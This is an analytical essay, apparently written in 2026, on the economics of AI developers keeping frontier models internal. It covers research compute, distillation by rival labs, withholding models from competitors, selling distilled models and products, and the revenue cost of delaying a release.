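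Of the uses in the table, running AI researchers seems to be growing fastest at OpenAI. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026, the top tenth of its researchers were each using more than $7,000 of inference a day at customer prices, compared with about $600 for the median researcher. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noticed that the median rose steeply from late July and guessed that staff had just got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated the recent growth at about a doubling every month.

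Even so, this was probably a small part of OpenAI's compute in August. If 2,000 researchers averaged $2,000 a day over 250 working days, they would use $1 billion a year, or 2% of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. The true share would be lower, since customer prices include a profit. One or two more doublings would bring it to 4%, Dean's figure for 2026.

The steepest change in the forecast is for 2027 and could still happen. But if the 2025 split has held, OpenAI would start with around 50% of its compute serving customers, rather than 28%.

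### How a turn inwards would look

A developer can start shifting compute towards internal use without reducing service to customers. Suppose it triples its compute in a year and cuts customers' share from 50% to 30%, with research getting the rest. Customers still get 80% more compute than before, while research gets more than four times as much. The first sign of the shift would be research spending growing faster than inference spending. If the developer publishes only its total compute costs, outsiders might instead see those costs growing faster than revenue.

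At first sight, Anthropic's third quarter fits this pattern. Its compute expense rose by about 78% from the second quarter and its revenue by 47%, so revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to $1.72. Anthropic estimated that price cuts had reduced its revenue by $600 million, which explains only about a sixth of the drop.

Anthropic blamed the drop mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term compute. If this capacity cost around 50% more than usual, that would explain the whole drop, and Patel's prices for immediately available capacity were even higher. So Anthropic may not have moved any chips towards research. Chip counts for each use would be much better evidence than spending, but developers rarely publish them.

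### Who gets the chips when they run short

Developers had to decide how to divide a limited supply of chips in 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an estimate that the world's capacity to produce tokens was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand appeared to be growing about tenfold. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies were on course to spend nearly $700 billion that year and still weren't buying enough compute to meet demand.

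The clearest case of a developer prioritising research is Microsoft, which put its own research ahead of Azure's customers. Anthropic's priorities are less clear. The company has said that it was short of compute, and Parekh, in the newsletter *AI*, cites Dario Amodei's remark in May that rapid growth had greatly increased its need for more. A shortage affects both researchers and customers, so it does not show which of them Anthropic put first. Anthropic responded by renting all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month, which let it put off some of the choice between research and customers.

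OpenAI may have put a product ahead of research when it made GPT-5. Epoch AI argues that the company used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's because a larger run would have needed more chips and more time, and OpenAI was under market pressure to release. Epoch is inferring OpenAI's motives from outside the company, and OpenAI probably still used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

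SpaceX went furthest in the other direction. It owns a frontier developer, SpaceXAI, but rented chips to that developer's rivals. Besides the Anthropic deal, it agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google from October 2026 for $920 million a month. Even so, by the middle of the year SpaceXAI had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, nearly twice as many as at the end of 2025. But SpaceX evidently thought some of its chips were worth more rented to Anthropic and Google than used for its own research. A developer with weaker models or fewer customers may reasonably conclude the same, even when the leaders want every chip they can get.

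## Withholding a model to keep it from rivals

In January 2026, Anthropic stopped engineers at xAI from using Claude. They had been using it through the coding tool Cursor to speed up their work, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses*. xAI co-founder Tony Wu told his team "We will get a hit on productivity", but added that losing access would push them to build their own coding models, according to Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI’s access to its models for coding*. xAI is now SpaceX's AI developer, SpaceXAI, and Anthropic rents chips from SpaceX.

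Rivals can use a released model for their own research, train on its outputs, or learn from it what is possible. A developer can shut out a competitor and still sell the model to everyone else. Withholding it from all customers makes sense only if narrower measures like this fail and rivals' access would harm the developer more than losing the sales would.

### Rivals that use the model for research

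A rival that rents the leader's model gets AI labour from the day of release, but only until its access ends. It also pays three to five times what the same work costs the leader, based on Dylan Patel's figures for cost and revenue per megawatt. But the rented model runs on the leader's chips, which helps a rival that has few of its own.

Several Chinese developers have used Claude in their AI research, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Alibaba used it to help build training environments and internal infrastructure and to study model architectures. SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs. Anthropic did not estimate how much this sped up their research.

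The usual defence is a contract that bars rivals from using the model. Such bans are common among leading developers, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, and developers sometimes also cut off a company that might pass access to a rival. In June 2025, while OpenAI was trying to buy the coding company Windsurf, Anthropic gave Windsurf less than five days' notice before cutting off its access, according to The State of AI. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI.

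After SpaceX bought Cursor in 2026, OpenAI announced that it would wind down its supply of models to Cursor because it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms (*Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, 2026). Anthropic instead promised more compute for Claude inside Cursor. It evidently thought that the business was worth the risk of helping a competitor, or that it could keep SpaceX's researchers from using Claude.

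Keeping rivals out is difficult. WinBuzzer's *xAI Reportedly Used Workaround to Train Grok With Claude Output* (2026) describes allegations that xAI kept collecting Claude's outputs after January, possibly through personal accounts and another coding service. A developer can instead weaken the model at the tasks that matter most to rivals, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. This works even when the developer doesn't know who the user is, but it also makes the model less useful to honest customers who do similar work.

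### Rivals that train on its outputs

A rival can train its model on the outputs of the leader's model. It can also have the leader's model grade its model's answers, then use those grades in training. If the leader later blocks access, the rival gets no new data, but its model keeps what it has already learned.

OpenAI began complaining publicly about this in early 2025. In February 2026 it informed a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September the company had accused seven, and its counts were much higher:

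| Developer | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | 151 million, May–July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May–July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | none | 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | none | 400,000 in 20 days |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count |

Anthropic gave no count for SenseTime, the seventh developer. The periods differ, and Anthropic may have become better at detecting distillation, so the table doesn't show how fast distillation has grown.

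Distillers quickly target new models. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) reports that Moonshot extracted significant data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Fable 5 came out in June and the report in September, so the extraction took about three months at most.

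How much the data is worth is much less clear. The three US agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' model development. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads a security research centre at Georgetown University, accepted that distillation helps but thought it unlikely to be even the main reason that Chinese developers keep up (*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, 2026). The agencies mostly infer distillation's importance from the scale of the campaigns, and some of their details look wrong. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025, but both came out later that year.

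The accusers also have their own interests. A political scientist at RAND suggested that the February disclosures may have been meant to strengthen the case against selling chips to China, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. That would be more reason to doubt what the companies chose to emphasize than the counts they reported.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) roughly estimates that distillation can cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Distillation does not take much data. DeepSeek needed about 4 billion tokens to pass on much of the reasoning ability of its R1 model to smaller ones, while MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. DeepSeek's smaller models did not fully match R1, though. On a mathematics competition where R1 scored 79.8%, a distilled model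 with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Distilled models may also do better on popular benchmarks than on other work.

Anthropic's defences have had mixed results. It bans accounts, checks some users' identities and shows only a summary of Claude's reasoning, because the full reasoning makes better training data. When it banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba switched to a second set. Z.ai gave up trying to distil Fable 5's cyber skills because the safeguards spoiled the results, but it then turned to an older Claude model and to another US company's best model. Stricter controls also have a commercial cost because, as Toner points out, they are likely to flag legitimate customers.

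Limited release has worked better so far. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only approved customers could use. This is good evidence for restricting access but weak evidence for withholding a model completely, because Anthropic was selling both models at the time.

### Rivals that learn what is possible

A release also shows competitors that an approach works, so they can put money and people into it with less risk. After OpenAI introduced o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several developers followed within months. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic needed only about two weeks. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, which made the model harder to distil, but the release still showed that such a model could be built.

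Rivals may need very few hints to build a similar model. After Google DeepMind showed how well AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of proteins, a small academic team that knew only the outline of its design built its own system within seven months. That system scored about 80% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2.

The leading company can protect itself by publishing less about its methods. Withholding the model adds protection only if the company also keeps the model's abilities secret, since announcing them may be enough to prompt rivals to try to match them. Even a rival that guesses the method immediately still needs months to train its own model.

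### The fast-follower argument

A fast follower is a developer that catches up cheaply by using or copying what the leader has released. Suppose the leader spends $10 billion on each of five generations of models, using each one to help build the next. A follower rents the leader's fourth-generation model and uses it to build its own fifth-generation model. The follower has then spent $10 billion plus the rent, compared with the leader's $50 billion.

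If a follower could catch up fully by renting the leader's model, leading would be a poor investment, and the leader would have a strong reason to stop selling models that can do research. But renting a model gives the follower only AI labour, not the chips for experiments and training, or the data, software and methods that the leader built up over four generations. The follower can recreate some of these with the model's help, but that also takes research. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not removed their need to do their own research.

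The earlier formulas can show how much the chips matter. If the two companies have equally good staff, the follower's pace of research as a share of the leader's is

(*M*<sub>F</sub> / *M*<sub>L</sub>) × (*C*<sub>F</sub> / *C*<sub>L</sub>)<sup>*b*</sup>

where *M*<sub>F</sub> and *M*<sub>L</sub> are the research multipliers that the follower and the leader get from AI, *C*<sub>F</sub> and *C*<sub>L</sub> are their research compute, and *b* is again the exponent on compute. If the follower gets full use of the leader's model, the two multipliers are equal and only compute separates them. The table takes *b* as one half and assumes that the leader's best model doubles its pace of research.

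| Type of rival | Compute compared with the leader's | Multiplier from its own model | Pace with its own model | Pace with the leader's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close competitor | 100% | 1.9 | 95% | 100% |
| Many chips, weaker model | 100% | 1.3 | 65% | 100% |
| Few chips, weaker model | 10% | 1.3 | 21% | 32% |

A close competitor hardly needs the leader's model because its own is nearly as good. A rival with few chips speeds up by about 50% with access, but still falls further behind. The argument for withholding a model is strongest when the rival has plenty of chips and a weaker model. SpaceXAI probably comes closest because of its large stock of chips, so it makes sense that Anthropic and OpenAI both took steps against it.

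Suppose the leader finishes a new generation every six months and releases it two months later. A follower with the same compute starts work on the next generation when the model is released and finishes six months later, always two months behind the leader. If the leader waits another four months before releasing, this follower also finishes four months later, as the leader intended.

A follower with a tenth of the compute would need 19 months for the same job, and by then the leader would be two generations further on. Distillation could help the follower a lot. If it helped as much as having five times the compute, the follower would finish in about eight and a half months, and its model would come out two and a half months after the leader's equivalent.

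Most Chinese developers have been in roughly this position. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and concludes that such companies probably can't make up the difference through efficiency.

### How far behind the open models are

Many of the developers accused of distillation publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158.2 three days later.

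A four-month lead may worry a leader because it must earn back the cost of each model quickly, and it might prefer to give its own researchers a few more months of exclusive use. But Epoch AI's figure measures how long followers take to catch up when the leaders release their models. Nobody knows how long they would take if the leaders didn't. Withholding would lengthen the lag a great deal if followers catch up mostly through distillation, but hardly at all if they do so mostly through their own research.

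The figure is even less informative about how good models are at AI research, because the index combines many benchmarks of general ability. Two models can be close on the index but further apart at AI research, as Anthropic's Model 2 and Mythos 5 were. An open model four months behind on the index might be much worse at AI research, especially if its developer trained it to do well on benchmarks.

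Anthropic's counts of exchanges have a similar weakness. Distillers mostly targeted coding, reasoning and tool use, which are all useful in research, but the counts don't show how well the distillers' models learned these skills. They also don't show whether those models can choose good experiments, which even the leaders' models do less reliably than they write code.

### How the size of the lead matters

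A developer whose rivals have matched its best model gains almost nothing by withholding it. The rivals can use their own models, and companies further behind can rent or distil another developer's, as Z.ai did when Fable 5 proved too difficult. The developer would lose sales without slowing anyone down. Withholding the model could slow competitors only if the other leading developers withheld theirs too.

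A large lead makes withholding more valuable, but only against some rivals. Suppose the leader's model makes research five times as fast, while the best model available to a rival with equal compute only doubles its speed. The rival would keep up if it could use the leader's model, but without it, the rival works at 40% of the leader's pace. After a year without access, it would be further behind by more than seven months of work at the leader's pace, and the leader could use that time to build an even better model. When Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in 2025, 12 mentioned competitive advantage as a reason to keep such models internal, making it the most common reason given.

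If the leader is ahead because it has far more chips, it may be able to sell rivals its best model and still pull away. A rival with a tenth of the compute would reach only 32% of the leader's pace even with full access, however good the model was. But the leader would have to monitor how much inference the rival bought, because a company that can rent enough AI labour doesn't need many chips of its own to run it.

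So the source of a company's lead matters as much as the size of the lead. A company that leads because it has a better model has more to fear from releasing it than one that leads because it has more compute. These advantages become harder to separate as AI takes over more of the research, because a company with more chips can also run more AI researchers. Epoch AI expects this to widen the gap between companies with a lot of compute and those with little, even if their shares of the world's chips stay the same.

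A leader with a stronger model in reserve can also sell one that is just good enough to beat the competition, then release the stronger one when a rival comes close. The threat of that release may discourage rivals from spending billions to catch up. But it may fail if a rival has a model in reserve too, and neither company can see what the other is holding back.

### Secrets that leak anyway

Withholding a model does not keep everything about it secret. Toner notes that an important research idea may fit in a single sentence and that researchers often take such ideas with them when they change employers. Secrets can also be stolen. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took details of how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a US court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of stealing confidential information, much of it about the company's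 AI chips. In April hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading developers.

Competitors can also make the same discovery independently, as they may have done with parts of the method behind reasoning models. For reasons like these, researchers in three of the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues doubted that a developer could hold on to its advantage by keeping models internal.

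Secrecy still has value even when some research leaks. Epoch AI cites an estimate that when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, a company's market value rises by 2–3%. Companies evidently learn from one another, but the effect is far too small to make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Epoch AI also cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's argument that companies have little reason to invest in research if others can freely copy the results. AI developers spend billions on research, so they must expect to keep a good share of the benefit.

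How quickly secrets leak should affect how long a developer withholds a model. If rivals will learn the important methods within six months, keeping the model internal for two years protects those methods for only the first six months, and the company gives up sales the whole time. Fast leaks are usually a reason to sell early. But rivals who know the methods still lack the model's labour until they have trained their own model, so the leader keeps that advantage for longer than it keeps the methods secret. Faster research would make a short period of secrecy more valuable.

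If someone stole the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, the advantage would end much more abruptly. Toner estimates that the file for a leading model is several terabytes, which makes it hard but possible to steal. A thief with enough chips could run the model at once, without the months of work or the training costs. The developer would then have given up the revenue from selling its model, and the rival it was most worried about would have the model anyway.

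## Selling products and smaller models in place of the best one

A developer can earn money from its best model without selling access to it. It can use the model to train a cheaper one and sell that, or use it to build products that companies with weaker models can't match. Either way, its own researchers keep the best model, and rivals can't rent it.

### Training a cheaper model from the best one

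Anthropic has said that frontier developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes one case in unusual detail. Meta used a very large model, Llama 4 Behemoth, as the "teacher" of a smaller one, Maverick, and released Maverick while Behemoth was still in training.

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text, and the text normally supplies a single right answer. A teacher model gives a probability for every possible token. If a sentence begins "The doctor prescribed", the text might continue with "penicillin", while the teacher also gives a high probability to "antibiotics" and almost none to "gravel". The smaller model learns which other answers would have been reasonable, so it learns more from each token. Meta trained Maverick on both kinds of answer, adjusting the balance during training,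 and saved compute by reusing predictions that Behemoth had to make for its own training. A rival distilling through a customer account usually gets only the finished text, so a developer can distill its own model more efficiently than a rival can.

The large model may be too expensive to offer widely. Behemoth had nearly 2 trillion parameters and used 288 billion of them for each token. Maverick used 17 billion, so it needed about a seventeenth of the computation per token. Maverick could run on a single server, while Behemoth would have needed about 25 H100 chips just to hold its parameters at one byte each.

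Suppose a million tokens cost $10 to produce with the large model and $0.60 with the small one. If customers want 1,000 trillion tokens a year, serving them costs $10 billion with the large model and $600 million with the small one. For $10 million, the large model could write a trillion tokens of training data, 250 times as much as DeepSeek used to teach its smaller models to reason. The developer pays to train the large model once, and can then use its output to pass its abilities on to every smaller model it sells.

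High serving costs may not last long, though. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* lists both models at $50 per million output tokens in June 2026, less than half the price of Mythos Preview, and by November Fable 5.2 cost $40. Cost therefore explains a delay of a few months better than it explains a decision never to sell a model.

One of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed, a PhD student, expected developers to keep their largest models unreleased and sell distilled versions, both to save money and to stop rivals from distilling the originals. The known cases fit this only partly:

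- Meta did use Behemoth as a teacher and never released it, but it had meant to. It postponed the launch more than once, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch*, and finally dropped the model because it performed poorly, according to Lockwood, in *Llama 4*.
- In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from its larger Muse model, for anyone to download (Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026)). But Meta was already selling access to a Muse model by then.
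- A rumour held that Anthropic had made Claude 3.5 Sonnet by distilling an unreleased Claude 3.5 Opus. Dario Amodei denied that any larger or more expensive model had played a part in Sonnet's training, as Willison noted.

Anthropic's Model 2 might be a closer match. If Anthropic trained models for customers on some of the data its staff generated with Model 2, it was selling part of what Model 2 could do without selling Model 2 itself.

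The approach depends on customers being content with the smaller model, and many probably would be. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and pitched it as equal to or better than the larger Fable 5 on many practical tasks at half the price (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude Opus 5*). Anthropic disclosed little about how it trained Opus 5 (*Claude Debuts Another Opus*), so it is unclear whether it used distillation. Either way, if a model at half the price does most customers' work equally well, the developer gives up fewer sales by keeping the larger one for research.

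Customers may be less forgiving if the developer weakens a model without telling them when it does so. Anthropic at first planned not to tell users when Fable 5's limits on frontier AI development took effect. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After an angry reaction, it reversed the policy within 48 hours and began visibly passing the affected requests to Opus 4.8, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic warned that visible limits are easier to get around, so it would have to block more harmless requests to keep them effective.

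### Using the best model to build products

The newsletter Big Technology made the case for products in July 2026. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* recommends a different strategy for each of three situations:

1. If one or two developers are far ahead, they should sell their models at a high markup, since customers have nowhere else to go.
2. If several developers are level, competition pushes down the price of models, so they should sell products built on top of them.
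3. If a developer has a narrow lead, it may do best to keep its strongest model and use it to build products that competitors can't build with older ones.

Big Technology put OpenAI and Anthropic in the third situation. Chinese open-weight models were catching up, and Google, Meta and SpaceX could afford to compete without making a profit, so there might soon be five to seven leading companies. If OpenAI and Anthropic were going to end up competing on products anyway, they might as well start while they had better tools. Many established software companies looked vulnerable because their products were ageing and their organisations were rigid.

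The argument is strongest if products keep customers longer than models do. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (Gertz and Kilcrease, 2026) points out that a new model typically has only a few months before a better one appears and an open-weight model matches it. Customers keep business software longer because switching is expensive and disruptive. A developer could use a four-month lead to win customers who stay for years.

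But low switching costs also make withholding a model risky. *Unit economics vs the singularity* argues that a developer that can't offer the cheapest models has to keep offering the best ones, or its customers will leave. Big Technology accepts that withholding would probably destroy the revenue developers earn from their APIs, which let other companies' software use their models.

How much revenue a developer loses by withholding its best model depends on how good its second-best model is. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 while conceding that it was weaker than Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 still beat OpenAI's and Google's public models on several important benchmarks, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). A developer in that position can hold back its best model and still have one of the best on the market. A developer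 with a narrow lead probably can't, because its second-best model will be behind its rivals' best. Withholding would therefore cost the most API revenue when the lead is narrow, which is when Big Technology recommends it.

The new products would have to make up for this loss, counting only the revenue they earn because the model is withheld. Suppose a developer loses $10 billion a year in API sales by withholding its model, and its new products earn $20 billion. If the same products would have earned $15 billion with the model on general sale, withholding it adds only $5 billion to their revenue, so the developer's total revenue is $5 billion lower.

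It also matters whether the product runs on the best model or the model only helped to build it. A coding assistant that runs on the best model uses as many chips as API access would, and rivals can buy a subscription and collect its outputs. An accounting program that the best model wrote might run on a much smaller model, or on none, and reveal little about the best model. But once the program is on sale, a rival can see what it does and, a few months later, have its own model write something similar.

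Meta, which was not in the lead, tried selling products without general API access. When it launched Muse Spark in April 2026, the model powered Meta's own chatbot, and the company was only considering API access for selected partners (Quartz, 2026). By July it had opened its first paid API, charging $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens for Muse Spark 1.1 (*Meta Sparks A Price War*). Meta has some of the world's most popular apps, so it needs API customers less than OpenAI or Anthropic do, but it evidently still saw something to gain by selling access.

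In an interview that week, Sam Altman rejected the idea of keeping the best models from the public. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," he said, and he called the concentration of power with AI terrifying. He expressed the same worry in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). These statements are some evidence of OpenAI's intentions, particularly since going back on them would be embarrassing. But Altman didn't promise to release each model by a certain date or to sell API access to it. OpenAI could offer everyone a model through ChatGPT while denying other companies the access they need to build competing products. It could also keep each model internal for six months before releasing it.

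### Keeping a model to earn money directly

A developer can also use its model to make money in another industry. Gertz and Kilcrease treat internal use as a fourth market, alongside businesses, consumers and governments. Their examples are picking stocks, designing drugs and targeting advertisements. Altman described a similar idea in 2019, when he said OpenAI would build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to make a return for investors.

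Trading is the clearest case, because an advantage there loses value when others share it. In the discussion of his essay *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*, Marcus Abramovitch gives the example of a 1% price difference between two bitcoin exchanges. If $100 million a year can be traded on it, a single trader makes $1 million. A second trader might halve the difference, leaving $500,000 for the two to share.

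Abramovitch estimates that the trading industry earns about $200 billion a year, and a single firm can earn as much as $50 billion. A developer starting from nothing would earn much less at first. A former trader in the same discussion thought a leading developer could, in under a year, be making $1 billion or more annually after expenses. Anthropic took in $1 billion of revenue about every 11 days in the first half of 2026, so trading would have to grow far beyond $1 billion a year before it could replace selling models. Safe Superintelligence, a smaller AI developer, is rumoured to trade using its own models already, but the only sources given in the discussion are a social media post and hearsay.

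Anthropic has gone further in drug development and announced programmes of its own. In spring 2026 an observer quoted by PharmaVoice did not expect Anthropic or OpenAI to start any. By September Anthropic had set up a biology lab, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026). It then announced the programmes in *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026), including some for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy.

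For a time, Anthropic's scientists also had a better tool than most outsiders. When Fable 5 came out in June, it passed most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, because Anthropic feared that people could misuse Fable 5's abilities. Anthropic's own protein designers were using Mythos 5, which sped up parts of their work about tenfold and produced strong drug candidates for 9 of 14 target proteins. Anthropic planned to let some outside biologists use the model without the safety limits. But the same policy would have given a head start in drug design to a developer that wanted one.

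A short head start can be worth more in drugs than in most fields. A rival may match the model within months, but a patent on a molecule the model found lasts about 20 years. But drugs take a long time to make money. 龙玥 writes in *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药* that Anthropic's first drug candidates could enter human trials in late 2028 at the earliest. They therefore can't pay for the next few years of chips.

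### Why outside firms may pay more

Shopping centres rent space to shops instead of running the shops, and one reader of Abramovitch's essay asked why selling AI should be any different. A drug company knows which diseases to work on, how to run a trial and how to deal with regulators. If a model would add $500 million to the drug company's profits but the developer could make only $200 million by using it in the same field, both gain from a sale at any price in between. The developer can also sell the same model to hospitals, banks and manufacturers, and it could not compete in all of those industries at once.

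Abramovitch accepts this for most businesses but thinks trading is an exception, because the profits are so large and developers already employ many former traders. But even in trading, a developer could sell exclusive access to one expert firm, much as OpenAI reportedly did with its fast mode for Jane Street. The developer would then avoid giving many firms the same advantage and wouldn't have to build a trading firm itself.

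Developers can buy expertise, but it is expensive. Anthropic paid $400 million for Coefficient Bio, which had fewer than 10 people, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic just paid $400 million for a startup*. That is more than $40 million per person. The team could help Anthropic build products for drug companies, so the purchase doesn't mean that Anthropic intends to keep its best biology tools to itself. *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that Anthropic described its own programmes as the best way to find out what holds up drug development. Anthropic is also working with six outside organisations, and Novo Nordisk has adopted its Claude Science product, according to *Novo looks to Anthropic’s AI models to ‘supercharge’ drug development* (Jensen, 2026). So far, Anthropic's drug work seems to complement selling models more than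 replace it.

Of an AI developer's customers, software companies are the least protected by their expertise. AI developers employ thousands of software engineers and use their own coding tools every day, so they know what a good product looks like. If a developer keeps a model for itself to compete with its customers, it will probably start with software.

### More launches and a wider gap

A developer can launch products and smaller models as often as ever while the gap between them and its best internal model grows. Suppose its internal models improve by 2 points a month on some index of ability, and every month it launches a model 1.5 points better than the last one it launched. After a year, customers have had 12 launches and 18 points of improvement, but the gap has grown by 6 points.

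The public models keep improving, because a better teacher model usually produces a better student model. The gap between the public models and the best internal one can also narrow suddenly, as it did for Anthropic's customers when Fable 5 came out in June 2026.

In the first days of September, Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3, Google launched Gemini 3.8 Flash while the larger Gemini 4 was still in training, and Anthropic updated Fable and Mythos, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). That week Altman told Axios (2026) that OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon". At least one of them, GPT-6 Astra, was nearly ready for customers, but OpenAI's staff had already been using it for weeks.

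## Revenue, investors and the cost of waiting

While only OpenAI's staff could use GPT-6 Astra, the company earned nothing from selling it. Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argued in June 2026 that a developer spends an enormous amount on training a frontier model and earns much of it back in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink (quoted in Willison, 2026). Each week of delay therefore uses up part of a short earning period.

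In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball was objecting to delays by the government, which had just taken Fable 5 away from the public and seemed to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a few companies. But a developer that chooses to wait loses the same sales. Ball had an interest in the matter, since he had recently announced in the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that he was going to work for OpenAI.

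People with less at stake make the same argument. When Field and colleagues asked researchers why developers might release models that can do AI research, financial pressure was the most common reason, coming up in 10 of the 25 interviews. A startup founder said "Holding a model back is expensive," and pointed out that developers need to raise another $20 billion every year and must show investors growing revenue to get it.

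### What a delay costs

By the time a model is ready, its developer has already paid to train it, and that expense is the same whether the developer releases the model or waits. The cost of waiting is the lost sales.

Suppose a new model would bring in $1 billion a week for 26 weeks, until rivals match it, and very little after that. If the rivals will be ready on the same date whatever the developer does, delaying the release by four weeks loses $4 billion, or 15% of the total, and delaying it by twelve weeks loses $12 billion, or 46%.

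Sales are unlikely to be so even. They might start high and fall as rivals get closer, in which case a delay removes the best weeks. Or they might start low and rise as customers switch, in which case the model has less time to build up sales before rivals arrive. Both patterns make the delay more expensive, and if the rise or fall is steady they do so by the same amount:

| Sales over the 26 weeks ($26 billion in total) | Lost to a four-week delay | Lost to a twelve-week delay |
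|---|---|---|
| Even | $4.0 billion (15%) | $12.0 billion (46%) |
| Falling steadily to zero | $7.4 billion (28%) | $18.5 billion (71%) |
| Rising steadily from zero | $7.4 billion (28%) | $18.5 billion (71%) |
| Even, but an older model earns $600 million a week during the delay | $1.6 billion (6%) | $4.8 billion (18%) |

The last row is probably the most realistic for an established developer, because most of its customers will keep paying for the older model during the first weeks of a delay. The developer then loses only the extra revenue the new model would have brought in.

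The example also depends on when rivals catch up. If they need only four months and sales are steady over that time, a twelve-week delay loses about 70% of those sales. But some rivals catch up by distilling the new model or copying its approach, and they can't start until it comes out. Against them, a delay postpones the earning period without shortening it, so the developer earns roughly the same money later. Ball's argument therefore works best against another leading developer doing its own research.

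OpenAI's launch of Astra gives a rough idea of how much revenue a developer gives up by delaying a release. *TickerTrends Tracked a Slowdown in OpenAI’s ARR Growth* (TickerTrends, 2026) estimates that the company's annualised revenue, its current rate of sales stretched over a full year, rose from $44.5 billion on 27 August to $55.2 billion on 2 October. OpenAI began rolling out Astra on 3 September. If Astra was responsible for the whole increase, it added about $200 million in revenue a week. Releasing it four weeks earlier would have brought in roughly $800 million more, and twelve weeks earlier about $2.5 billion more.

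These sums are large, but they are only around 2% and 5% of OpenAI's annual revenue. The estimates could be too high, because OpenAI's revenue was already growing before Astra, or too low, if Astra kept customers who would otherwise have left.

The gains from waiting could easily be larger than $800 million. In the earlier example, moving compute into research broke even when a year of research was worth $126 billion. At that value, a little over two days of research is worth $800 million, so a four-week delay might pay for itself if it set OpenAI's main rivals back by three days. The gains would have to come from slowing rivals or freeing chips for research, because OpenAI's own researchers could use Astra whether or not customers had it.

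### Bills that a delay does not postpone

A modest fall in revenue can cause a much larger percentage fall in profit if a developer's costs are fixed. Suppose the developer in the example owes $22 billion for chips, data centres and staff over the 26 weeks, and makes a profit of $4 billion if it releases on time. If the older model keeps selling, a four-week delay cuts the profit to $2.4 billion. A twelve-week delay reduces revenue by only 18% but turns the profit into a loss of $800 million.

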